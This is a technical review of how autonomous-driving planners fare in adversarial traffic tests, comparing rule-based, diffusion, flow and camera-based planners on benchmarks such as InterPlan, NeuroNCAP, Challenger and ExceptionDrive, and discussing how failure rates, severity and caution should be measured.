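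### Why Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner change places

Flow Planner beats Diffusion Planner by 12 points on the full InterPlan set and by 11 on InterPlan10, but it fails more often than Diffusion Planner in the avoidable scenarios of Zeng and colleagues. The scoring rules can explain much of this reversal. InterPlan gives zero to a planner that gets stuck in front of an obstacle, while the other test counts only at-fault collisions and leaving the road. A planner that tends to stop will therefore do badly on InterPlan and well on the other test.

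InterPlan-LongTail leaves out blocked roads and stationary obstacles, and Flow Planner's lead falls to 1.1 points there. This suggests that its advantage comes from getting past obstacles, but the evidence is only indirect because LongTail also differs from the other versions in its pedestrians and traffic.

The two tests also use different dangers. Flow Planner is known to do badly when the car ahead brakes hard. InterPlan's other cars drive cautiously or assertively, but none of them brakes in order to endanger the ego vehicle. Flow Planner could therefore be good at getting around a parked car but worse at stopping behind a moving car.

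A shorter following distance would produce this pattern, because it would help a planner make progress in dense traffic but leave it less room when the car ahead brakes. Neither study reports how closely the two planners follow other cars. A tester could measure this in the original scenes without running any attack.

The sampling method is a less likely explanation. Nie and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner with two procedures for removing the noise, and it scored 50.07 and 49.86 on the full set. The number of scenarios matters more. If InterPlan10 has 80 scenarios, an 11-point lead equals about nine runs going from a perfect score to zero. The difference is substantial, but neither paper gives an uncertainty interval for it.

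### A rule-based planner that can change lanes

RAD shows how much of InterPlan's difficulty comes from a planner's limited choice of manoeuvres. Ghosh and colleagues started with PDM-Closed, which builds its set of possible paths once, at the beginning of a run. If a parked car later blocks those paths, every candidate plan still follows one of them. RAD changes this in several ways:

- It searches the lane map again at every timestep, from the car's current position.
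- It adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic.
- It adds a library of typical paths from human driving, such as swerves around an obstacle.
- It prefers plans that end closer to the destination.
- When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction.

These changes raised the InterPlan score from 42 to 72 without a neural network. On Test14-hard in reactive mode, the score rose from 75.19 to 80.53, and on Val14 it barely changed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenarios considered hard are difficult only for a planner that can't change lanes.

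The same researchers also built LAD, a planner based on a small language model. It scored 40 on InterPlan, compared with 25 for Diffusion Planner. Combining LAD with RAD gave a score of 74, only 2 points more than RAD alone.

RAD's score may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of test. Its developers measured the value of individual components on InterPlan scenarios outside the benchmark, where preferring plans near the destination raised the score from 84.31 to 90.22, and relaxing the rules at blockages raised it to 92.99. The benchmark scenarios were new to the planner but used familiar types of edit. These results also don't show how RAD responds to a sudden cut-in. Its wider choice of paths could help it swerve, but entering the oncoming lane could create new dangers.

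### Pedestrians and red lights

In ten InterPlan scenarios, the closest to an adversarial attack, a pedestrian steps out as the ego vehicle approaches. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, plain IDM scored 66 on these and PDM-Closed only 48. With ten scenarios, the gap is about two runs, but PDM-Closed's good overall score doesn't come from handling pedestrians well. It assumes constant speeds, so it predicts that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will stay there.

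Zhao and Soatto changed this prediction. Their planner keeps PDM-Closed's candidate plans but uses a diffusion model to predict what other road users will do. For each candidate it draws two kinds of prediction. Normal predictions come straight from the model. For adversarial ones, guidance pulls the road user who would come closest to the ego vehicle towards the candidate plan. The planner then calculates the expected cost

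$$\text{cost} = (1-w)\,C_{\text{normal}} + w\,C_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where *w* is the weight on adversarial behaviour, and picks the plan with the lowest cost.

Suppose a planner gives keeping speed a penalty of 1 if a pedestrian waits and 100 if the pedestrian steps out, and gives slowing down penalties of 3 and 5. If stepping out has weight *w* = 0.01, the weighted penalty is 1.99 for keeping speed and 3.02 for slowing down, so the planner keeps its speed. At *w* = 0.05, the penalties are 5.95 and 3.10, so it slows down. The switch happens at about *w* = 0.02. A planner that considered only the worst case would slow down for every pedestrian on the pavement.

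Zhao and Soatto tested the method with one pedestrian stepping into the road, with several, and with a car running a red light. They report that it made the planner robust without making it overly cautious. The alternatives were also versions of PDM-Closed, so the tests do not compare Diffusion Planner or Flow Planner with rules. The results suggest that a rule-based planner can benefit from using a diffusion model to make predictions that include unlikely but dangerous behaviour.

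### The comparison in CARLA

Atasever and colleagues ran planners from several research communities in the CARLA simulator. They scored whole routes and also split the routes into individual traffic scenarios, which are based on common pre-crash situations. The penalty factor in CARLA's driving score is 1 for a run without violations. The table shows the five planners that received object positions from the simulator.

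| Planner | Type | Score on scenarios | Share completed | Penalty factor | Score on whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rule-based | 53.1 | 76.0% | 0.66 | 72.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Imitation | 53.0 | 75.7% | 0.61 | 75.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 42.8 | 67.6% | 0.69 | 74.4 |
| MTR+MPC | Learned prediction with optimisation | 30.4 | 68.5% | 0.46 | 20.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Diffusion | 29.8 | 54.9% | 0.53 | 27.6 |

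Diffusion Planner finished the smallest share of the scenarios and also committed many violations, so excessive caution alone does not explain its low completion rate. But the comparison is weak evidence about diffusion as a method. The two lowest-scoring planners in the table, Diffusion Planner and MTR+MPC, both had to use translated CARLA maps, while the other three were made for CARLA. MTR+MPC's prediction network was also trained on Waymo recordings. A diffusion planner trained on CARLA data would be a fairer test.

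CaRL matched PlanT 2.0 and scored slightly higher than PDM-Lite on whole routes, but it scored about 10 points lower than both on individual scenarios. Long stretches of ordinary driving can raise a route score without showing how a planner handles dangerous moments.

Exact object positions did not guarantee a better score either. TF++, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 55.9 on the scenarios, more than any planner in the table.

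### Self-play and training against an adversary

None of these comparisons includes the Gigaflow planner, which learned entirely by self-play. Most of the road users in its training were trying to reach a destination, not to cause a crash, and its failure rate against deliberate attacks is still unknown.

The closest evidence comes from AWM-Planner, which Nie and colleagues describe as self-play fine-tuning. They start with Plan-R1, a planner whose network also predicts how the surrounding traffic will move. They copy this traffic model, add an input that marks one or two road users as attackers, and train the copy by rewarding the attackers when the planner does worse.

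With two attackers, the method has to work out how much each contributed. It reruns the scene with one of them switched back to normal driving and compares the planner's reward, *U*:

$$\text{credit}_i = U(\text{without attacker } i) - U(\text{with both})$$

Suppose the planner's reward is 10 without an attack, 8 with only the first attacker, 7 with only the second and 3 with both. Each attacker's credit is the further drop in reward when it joins the other, so the first gets 7 − 3 = 4 and the second gets 8 − 3 = 5. Together they reduce the reward by 7. Each attacker's training signal combines its own credit with this joint effect, so two cars can learn to box in the ego vehicle even if neither would do much harm alone.

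The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner, concentrating on the worst quarter of cases, where it falls furthest behind the original Plan-R1. For example, if an attack by two cars is the more damaging kind and has a 10% chance of being chosen, it makes up 0.10 of that 0.25, so its weight rises from 10% to 40%.

This training raised Plan-R1's score by 5 points on InterPlan10 and by 6 on LongTail. The InterPlan10 result is stronger evidence because the researchers who trained the planner also designed LongTail. On Test14-hard in non-reactive mode, the score rose from 77.45 to 80.05. The standard deviation over three training runs was only 0.40, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain this gain.

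The extra weight on the worst cases seems to matter most. Without it, the Test14-hard score was 77.40, about the same as the original planner's. When the researchers instead removed the terms that preserve normal driving, the planner kept its gain on Test14-hard but fell below the original on Test14-random in reactive mode, from 90.04 to 88.60.

### Rule-based planners against diffusion and flow planners

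Rule-based planners score higher than Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner in most of these comparisons. PDM-Closed beats both on all three versions of InterPlan, and even the IDM entry beats them by more than 7 points on LongTail. The reactive planner on CommonRoad and PDM-Lite in CARLA also do better, although the software differences make those results less reliable.

The main disagreement comes from Test14-hard, where the traffic mode decides the order:

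| Test14-hard | Other cars repeat the recording | Other cars follow IDM |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.08 | 75.19 |
| Diffusion Planner | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Flow Planner | 76.47 | 70.42 |

PDM-Closed loses by about 11 points when the other cars don't react and wins by about 5 when they follow IDM, the rule PDM-Closed is based on. It also scores below Diffusion Planner when a learned model drives the traffic, in the frozen-policy test that Nie and colleagues ran on these scenarios. However, the way Test14-hard was selected puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. The rule-based lead on InterPlan has a weakness similar to that of PDM-Closed's win in IDM traffic, because InterPlan's cars also follow IDM or a modified version of it.

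No study here tests PDM-Closed, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner on the same set of avoidable attacks. Testing PDM-Closed on the scenarios of Zeng and colleagues would be informative, because it predicts that other cars will keep a constant speed and so could respond late when the car ahead brakes.

A planner may be able to combine rules with a generative model. In the results Ghosh and colleagues collect for Val14 in reactive mode, rule-based refinement raises Diffusion Planner's score from 82.80 to 92.90 and Flow Planner's from 83.31 to 92.38. These gains of 9 to 10 points are far larger than the difference between the two planners, and they reverse the planners' order. Even the controller can matter more than the type of generative model. LAD gained 4 points on the same test when the researchers replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one.

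## Results for planners that drive from camera images

A planner that drives from camera images has to detect the adversary before it can avoid it, so the tester needs images of the attack as well as the adversary's coordinates. Software has to render these images, and in closed-loop tests it has to render new ones each time the ego vehicle moves. If the planner crashes, it may have missed the adversary, detected it but planned badly, or reacted to a flaw in the images.

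Four camera-based planners appear in most of the results: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive picks its path from a small set of typical ones, while DiffusionDrive generates its path by diffusion. All four were trained on nuScenes.

### NeuroNCAP's collision courses

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built NeuroNCAP, a fixed closed-loop test, from 14 recorded nuScenes drives. For each drive they trained a neural renderer, a network that learns the scene from the recorded images and can show it from new positions and with vehicles moved. They removed all moving road users and put one vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds.

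- In a stationary scenario, the other vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner can brake or steer around it.
- In a frontal scenario, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the crash, so the planner has to steer.
- In a side scenario, a vehicle crosses the road ahead, and the planner can brake or pass in front of it.

The other vehicle follows a fixed path and never reacts. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to that vehicle's position, angle and speed. A full test has 2,000 runs, but these are small variations on only 20 scenarios.

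A run without a collision scores 5. A collision scores

$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where *v_i* is the impact speed and *v_r* the impact speed if the planner had done nothing. Braking from 15 to 6 m/s before the crash therefore earns 2.4 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses the planners' own detections. The rule keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m of the car's centre line. The correction step moves a finished plan away from places where the network predicts other road users will be. The table shows how often each version collided.

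| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

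UniAD and VAD usually drove into a stationary vehicle, even though a one-line rule using their own detections would have avoided the collision. The correction step helped a lot, but it adjusts each point of the path separately and sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle.

### Challenger's adversarial videos

*Challenger* produces videos for an open-loop test. It picks a random vehicle from a nuScenes scene and generates possible paths for it with a diffusion model. A scoring function gives higher scores to paths that stay on the road and pass close to the ego vehicle without touching anything. For several rounds, *Challenger* adds noise to the best paths, removes it and scores the results. It discards any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow its recorded path. A second diffusion model then renders the scene for six cameras.

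The test has 156 scenes. The researchers also re-rendered the ordinary scenes without an attack, which shows the effect of rendering alone. The table gives the average collision rate of the planners' three-second plans.

| Planner | Original images | Same scenes, re-rendered | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
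| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack is 17 times its rate on the original images and 10 times its rate on the re-rendered ones. The re-rendered images are the fairer control, though the two controls differ by only a handful of collisions. Few cars in the re-rendered images are as close as the adversary, and close objects are often hard to render, so this control may not capture the full effect of rendering errors.

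Attacks that work on one of these planners often work on the others too. When one planner failed in a scene, a second planner also failed in that scene 44.7% to 85.1% of the time, depending on the pair. A planner fails a scene if even one of its roughly 39 plans there leads to a collision, so these rates are much higher than those in the table. To judge how much of the overlap comes from shared weaknesses, a reader would need to compare each rate with the second planner's failure rate over all 156 scenes.

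### Fine-tuning on attacks against each planner

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, from October 2026, used both tests to measure the effect of adversarial training. Finding one attack against a camera-based planner takes about 60 attempts, and rendering one scene takes 1.4 GPU-hours. To avoid rendering during the search, the researchers copied the planning head, the last part of the network, which turns information extracted from the images into a path. They froze the copy and trained a small adapter to supply it with the same kind of information from the true positions of objects and lanes. Because this surrogate needs no images, the researchers could calculate how each change to the adversary's steering or acceleration would affect the plan.

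For each attack, the researchers ran a separate search for an escape path that stays at least 4 m from the adversary after a one-second reaction delay. They dropped the 15% of attacks that had no such path in the search results. They rendered 50 of the remaining scenes for each planner and fine-tuned only its planning head, using the escape paths as the correct answers.

They compared this with three other kinds of training scene, again 50 of each. Recovery scenes move the ego vehicle off its path and have no adversary. Scripted scenes contain a stationary or oncoming vehicle. Challenger-style scenes come from Challenger's generator and use the recorded path as the correct answer. Every fine-tuned result is the mean of three training runs.

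| Scenes added to the training data | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Challenger | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 1.00% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 0.94% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 0.91% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% | 0.87% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Attacks on the planner itself | 12.2% | 0.86% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

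Training each planner on scenes designed to attack it roughly halved its closed-loop collision rate and did not increase collisions in ordinary nuScenes scenes. The choice of target mattered more for DiffusionDrive, which still collided in 30.8% of runs after training on scenes that targeted SparseDrive, compared with 15.7% for SparseDrive after training on scenes that targeted DiffusionDrive. The search found mostly cut-ins against DiffusionDrive, but a mixture of cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking against SparseDrive.

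The escape paths account for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers kept the scripted scenes but used their own escape paths as the answers, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Replacing the scripted scenes with targeted attacks lowered it by another 11.6 percentage points.

### When open loop and closed loop disagree

Without fine-tuning, SparseDrive outperforms DiffusionDrive on both tests. The fine-tuned versions rank differently on the two tests. DiffusionDrive with Challenger-style training ranks first of the ten versions on Challenger and last on NeuroNCAP. Its small rise in closed-loop collisions is well within the variation between training runs, so the training probably made no difference to those collisions.

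The reversal may be due to how *Challenger* selects its scenes. The recorded path is always safe, so a planner can pass by following it and ignoring the adversary. The Challenger-style training data teaches planners to do this. In NeuroNCAP, a planner that ignores the other vehicle crashes. Because the two tests differ in the kind of danger as well as in whether the planner's actions affect what happens next, the reversal cannot be attributed to open-loop testing alone.

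Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (*CriticalScenes*, 2026) found a similar disagreement when both tests used collision courses. They fine-tuned UniAD and SparseDrive on generated scenes and tested them in open loop on 20 new ones, then in NeuroNCAP.

| Planner | Distance from the reference escape after 3 s | Open-loop collisions at 3 s | NeuroNCAP collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 16.8 m | 9.6% | 66.7% |
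| UniAD, after | 2.0 m | 3.6% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, before | 2.0 m | 10.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.4 m | 7.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD improved far more than SparseDrive in open loop but far less in closed loop. SparseDrive even moved further from the reference path, probably because there is more than one way to avoid a crash. Its closed-loop result may slightly overstate its improvement, since the researchers selected the training stage with the best closed-loop performance. The two tests also use different scenes and renderers, but a tester with only the open-loop results would have expected UniAD to benefit most.

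### One planner with several collision rates

Before any fine-tuning, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP is 28.0% in the October study, 52.7% in the work of Theocharous and colleagues, and 93.9% in *ImagiDrive* (2025). These differences are larger than most of the improvements the papers report.

Much of the variation in UniAD's reported collision rate comes from whether the correction step was used. UniAD's published version includes the step and collided in 68.7% of runs in the original test, close to the 66.7% that Theocharous and colleagues measured. *ImagiDrive* lists 88.6%, the rate without the step. A similar difference in settings might explain the variation in SparseDrive's rates, but the papers do not establish this.

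*AutoVLA-D* (2026) reports that its planner, built on a vision-language model, collided in 36% of runs, compared with 94% for SparseDrive. The October study reported a collision rate of 28.0% for SparseDrive, which would make the new planner look worse than SparseDrive. Planners can therefore be ranked only if the same team ran them with the same set-up.

### ExceptionDrive and an older planner in first place

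*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits hazards into nuScenes images, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes covering 21 types of hazard. The test is open-loop and scores each plan by its distance from a marked hazard region, because the human driver's path may run through the added hazard.

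The main measure is a clearance score. A plan that enters the region scores zero. Any other plan scores

$$\min\left(\frac{d}{d_{\text{safe}}},\; 1\right)$$

where *d* is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and *d*_safe is the required distance. The best planner, ST-P3 from 2022, averaged 21.03%. Luo and colleagues describe the measure in places as the share of scenes with a safe response, but it gives partial credit. A planner that kept half the required distance in every scene would score 50% without responding properly in any of them.

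The last column below divides the clearance score by the share of scenes in which the planner stayed out of the region.

| Planner | Clearance score | Enters the hazard region | Average score when it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 21.03% | 78.11% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 19.64% | 78.92% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 18.66% | 79.51% | 91% |
| VAD | 13.89% | 80.26% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 10.37% | 81.93% | 57% |
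| OmniDrive | 9.52% | 83.36% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 4.86% | 92.13% | 62% |

DrivoR is clearly last, but ST-P3's first place is much less certain. ST-P3 entered the hazard region in about 26 fewer scenes than Impromptu VLA. If the scenes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about one percentage point, which is larger than the difference. Many edited scenes share the same original, so they are not independent and the actual standard error may be larger.

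ST-P3 may also avoid hazards by accident. *AutoVLA-D* reports that in ordinary nuScenes scenes, ST-P3's plans stray 2.11 m from the human's path on average, compared with 0.37 m for VAD. If a hazard lies on the path a human would take, an inaccurate planner is more likely to drive past it. The edit also changed ST-P3's plans slightly less than VAD's (1.57 m versus 1.68 m on average), so there is no sign that ST-P3 reacted more strongly.

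As a control, the tester can count how often each planner's plan for the original image, which has no hazard, crosses the place where the hazard will appear. If ST-P3 already avoids that place more often than the others, its lead has little to do with the hazard. The main results don't include this count.

The rates may also be high for all seven planners because some scenarios left a car at the recorded speed too little time to stop or steer away. Luo and colleagues checked that the edits were plausible and that the conflict was clear, but these checks do not rule out that possibility.

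### Separating perception from planning

The easiest check is to look at what the planner detected before each crash. In the October study, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its NeuroNCAP collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. DiffusionDrive's figure is 97.8% with a 30% cut-off and 89.3% with a 70% cut-off.

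Ljungbergh and colleagues call all crashes after a detection planning failures, but some may be prediction failures, because a planner can detect a car and still misjudge where it is going. In their side scenarios, UniAD located 92% of vehicles that were 5 to 15 m away, but correctly predicted the position three seconds later for only 72%.

Another possible cause is a habit learned in training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the copycat problem, in which a planner learns that the car's current speed usually predicts its next speed. The planner then keeps going when the car ahead slows down, even if it has detected that car.

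A more direct test is to run the same planning head twice through each scenario, once with the camera images and once with the true object positions:

| With images | With true positions | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | Planning or prediction |
| Crash | No crash | Perception or rendering |
| No crash | Crash | The adapter that supplies the true positions |

The surrogate from the October study, built to find attacks, could also serve this purpose if it were more accurate. On ordinary nuScenes images, it reproduced only 57% of SparseDrive's colliding plans and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so a crash that disappears with true positions might only reflect an error in the adapter. The tester should use the second run to look for patterns across many scenarios, not to explain a single crash.

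Testers need real images to distinguish a planner's perception errors from errors caused by rendering. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both planners on the original and rendered versions of their 14 drives. UniAD's detection score was almost the same, at 0.490 on the original images and 0.489 on the rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Rendering therefore affected the two planners differently, but far too little to explain why VAD hit 96% of stationary vehicles. The attack itself has no real recording to compare against, so the tester can instead render it with a second renderer and check whether the same planners still crash.

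## What a difference in failure rates shows about robustness

Suppose planner A fails 12% of the adversarial scenarios and planner B fails 20%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A still may not handle danger better than B. It may drive better with or without an attack, or drive more slowly, or the severity or mix of scenarios in the test may happen to suit it. A tester can check each of these explanations with a few more measurements.

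### Level and drop

Ranking planners by their results under attack (the level) can give a very different order from ranking them by the change the attack causes (the drop). In the frozen-policy test by Nie and colleagues, each planner drove Test14-hard once in normal traffic controlled by a learned model and once with the adversaries.

| Planner | Score, normal traffic | Score, with adversaries | Drop | Change in collision sub-score | Change in progress sub-score |
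|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM-Planner | 77.67 | 74.53 | 3.14 | −1.8 | −4.5 |
| PLUTO | 76.63 | 73.60 | 3.03 | −0.4 | −6.4 |
| Plan-R1 | 75.86 | 71.71 | 4.15 | −0.9 | −5.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.81 | 68.10 | 2.71 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| PlanTF | 69.62 | 66.89 | 2.73 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.45 | 64.20 | 1.25 | +1.3 | −3.6 |
| IDM with MOBIL | 55.64 | 53.21 | 2.43 | −0.4 | −4.6 |

PDM-Closed loses the fewest points with adversaries, 1.25, but ends at 64.20, while PLUTO loses 3.03 and ends at 73.60. PLUTO is the better choice of the two for this kind of traffic because its final score is higher. The drop measures how much the adversaries hurt one planner, which is more useful to a developer looking for a specific weakness. The seven planners finish in the same order with and without adversaries, so the attack would not have changed anyone's choice in this test.

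A planner can also have a small drop because its starting score is low. If it already scores zero in a scenario, an adversary can't lower its score there. IDM has the lowest score in both kinds of traffic but the second-smallest drop in points. As a share of its starting score, its drop is 4.4%, the second largest of the seven, so the ranking depends on whether the tester measures drops in points or as shares. With failure rates, the tester can instead take the scenarios a planner passes without the attack and count how many it fails with the attack.

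The planners lost points mostly on progress and time to collision. No collision sub-score fell by more than 2 points, and two rose. One point on Test14-hard corresponds to about three runs. The scores show that the adversaries hindered all seven planners, but they are weak evidence of which planner the adversaries would cause to crash. Nie and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with ordinary benchmark results. PDM-Closed scores 65.45 here without an adversary and 75.19 on the same scenarios when the other cars follow IDM.

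When an attack reverses the order of two planners, the one that performs worse under attack also has the larger drop in performance, so both measures give the same ranking. In the highway scenes of Pal and colleagues, SSDS-DP was 4 points ahead of Diffusion Planner without an adversary and 13 points behind with one.

### One severity is one point on a curve

Zeng and colleagues tested Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner at two severities. In the harder version, the adversary brakes to a stop, and an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted would have to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. In the cut-ins, the adversary moves into the ego vehicle's lane before braking. Each row compares the two severities on the same cases.

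| Attack | Cases | Diffusion Planner, default | Diffusion Planner, harder | Flow Planner, default | Flow Planner, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, nuScenes | 64 | 8% | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| Braking, CommonRoad | 82 | 9% | 28% | 14% | 57% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 62 | 2% | 15% | 9% | 58% |

The two planners' failure rates differ by 5 to 7 points at the default severity and by 29 to 43 points at the harder one. A tester who ran only the default scenarios could reasonably have called the planners similar. Even the harder braking scenarios on nuScenes stayed well within what a car's brakes can do.

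Diffusion Planner is ahead at both severities, but two planners can also change places as scenarios get harder. Suppose planner A starts braking 0.5 seconds after a cut-in but only at 3 m/s², while planner B takes a full second and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, the cut-in formula for closing speed Δ*v*, reaction time *t_r* and braking *b*, solved for the gap, gives

$$g = \Delta v\, t_r + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

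| Closing speed | Gap A needs | Gap B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.7 m | 6.8 m |
| 8 m/s | 14.7 m | 12.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 21.7 m | 17.1 m |

Only B crashes in a test with a closing speed of 3 m/s and a gap of 3.3 m, while only A crashes at 10 m/s and 19 m. The two curves cross at a closing speed of about 5.3 m/s, so testing on only one side of that point gives a correct result for that side but doesn't reveal the reversal. Zeng and colleagues also generated braking scenarios at two intermediate severities, with median required braking of 1.5 and 1.75 m/s². Running the planners on those would show whether Flow Planner gets worse steadily or suddenly.

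Severity can have more than one dimension. For cut-ins, *To Route or to Adapt?* maps the time to collision over a grid of seven starting gaps and six speeds. A grid like this can show that one planner has trouble with small gaps and another with high speeds, which a single severity scale would not show.

How easily a driving system fails also doesn't determine how severe its failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured both by disturbing driving models that combine vision and language. It took stronger disturbances to cause failures at stop signals than in lane keeping, but 11.8% of the stop-signal failures were severe, compared with 2.9% of the lane-keeping failures. Similarly, one planner might often scrape other cars while another rarely crashes but does so at full speed. Recording the impact speed of every collision is enough to detect this difference.

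### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat and colleagues proposed an alternative to a single rate in November 2026. Their failure-boundary profiles change one measured quantity in small steps, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, and run each driving agent several times at every step. They then estimate two curves. Commitment is the probability that the agent tries to get through, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. The boundary is the value *x*\* at which a curve crosses one half. If the results are mixed, they find it by fitting

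$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

where *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. If an agent always fails below some width and always succeeds above it, they take the midpoint between the two neighbouring widths.

In one set of scenarios, the gap shrinks from 3.64 m to zero in 12 steps. The car is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers count any gap under 2.30 m as blocked.

| Agent | Usually tries from | Usually passes cleanly from | Stops in blocked runs |
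|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

TFv6 and BridgeDrive need almost the same width to pass cleanly, so they are about equally competent, and a pass rate over the passable widths would hardly separate them. When the gap is too narrow, however, TFv6 stops, while BridgeDrive keeps going and pushes a parked car out of the way, in one case as far as 55 m. A developer can also use the profile to see what to fix. BridgeDrive needs to stop when a gap is too narrow, and HiP-AD needs to judge widths better, because it tries gaps up to 30 cm narrower than it can manage.

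Bulat and colleagues summarise each profile as decision accuracy, the average of the clean-pass rate where the agent should go and the stop rate where it should not. An agent that always stops scores 0.50. Over three sets of scenarios, the expert scored 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest ordinary driving score of the nine entries. But the average can hide a change for the worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a warehouse robot that they evaluated the same way, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, with the robot now passing every passable gap but no longer stopping at any blocked ones.

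The method would suit adversarial tests if the tester varied the required braking and looked for the value at which each planner fails half the time. But at a left turn across oncoming traffic, several agents crashed at easy gaps as well as hard ones, so their curves had no clear boundary. The estimate for TFv6 was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61. A boundary also applies only to the situation in which the tester measured it. SimLingo needed a wider gap between parked cars than any other agent, but it passed through the narrowest gap in another set of scenarios, with a vending machine and street barriers. Testing seven agents with three runs per step already took about 220 hours on one graphics card.

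### Caution

A planner that drives slowly or keeps a long distance from other cars will fail fewer attacks, even if it reacts badly. If a planner's car follows another at the same speed and both brake equally hard, it avoids a crash when the time gap between them is longer than the planner's reaction time. Planner A reacts in 0.6 seconds and keeps a gap of 0.9 seconds. Planner B reacts in 1.5 seconds and keeps a gap of 2 seconds. Both avoid a crash when the car ahead brakes, B with more room to spare. But if another car cuts in one second ahead and brakes at once, A still stops in time and B crashes.

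B's long gap makes it safer on the road, and a test should credit that. But the gap also lengthens trips and slows traffic, and it doesn't help when another driver cuts into it.

In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an optimiser that adjusts the plans of the camera-based planner VAD. One term in the optimiser rewards progress along the route. On 36 CARLA routes, the full system had 10 collisions. Without the progress term it had 2, but its average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s and it completed 15 routes instead of 22.

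Dividing by distance does not correct for this. The slower version also had fewer collisions per kilometre (0.79 compared with 3.18), but the danger on these routes is concentrated in particular places, and Hu and colleagues point out that a car that stalls may never reach them. Another version, in which they removed a check that rejects plans likely to hit something, gives a more informative result. It drove almost exactly the same distance and had 17 collisions, so driving further does not explain its extra collisions.

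Testers should therefore report progress alongside the failure rate, and measure it on the original scenes. Low progress under attack is ambiguous because slowing down may be the right response. The original scenes have no adversary, so low progress there reflects how the planner usually drives. Among the versions of Diffusion Planner that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on attacks, those that failed less generally also covered less distance in the original scenes.

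Suppose planner A fails 12% of the attacks and covers 100% of the human driver's distance in the original scenes, while planner B fails 9% and covers 94%. Neither is better on both measures. If A is rule-based, the tester can lower its target speed until it also covers 94%, then run the attacks again. If A's failure rate falls to 8%, B's advantage came from driving more slowly. This test is harder if A is a learned planner, because its speed is part of what the network has learned.

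An average over many scenes can also miss caution that appears only in certain places. TFv6 did not drive past a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. A tester could expose this caution by leaving the adversary in place and removing the attack, so that the scene looks dangerous but isn't.

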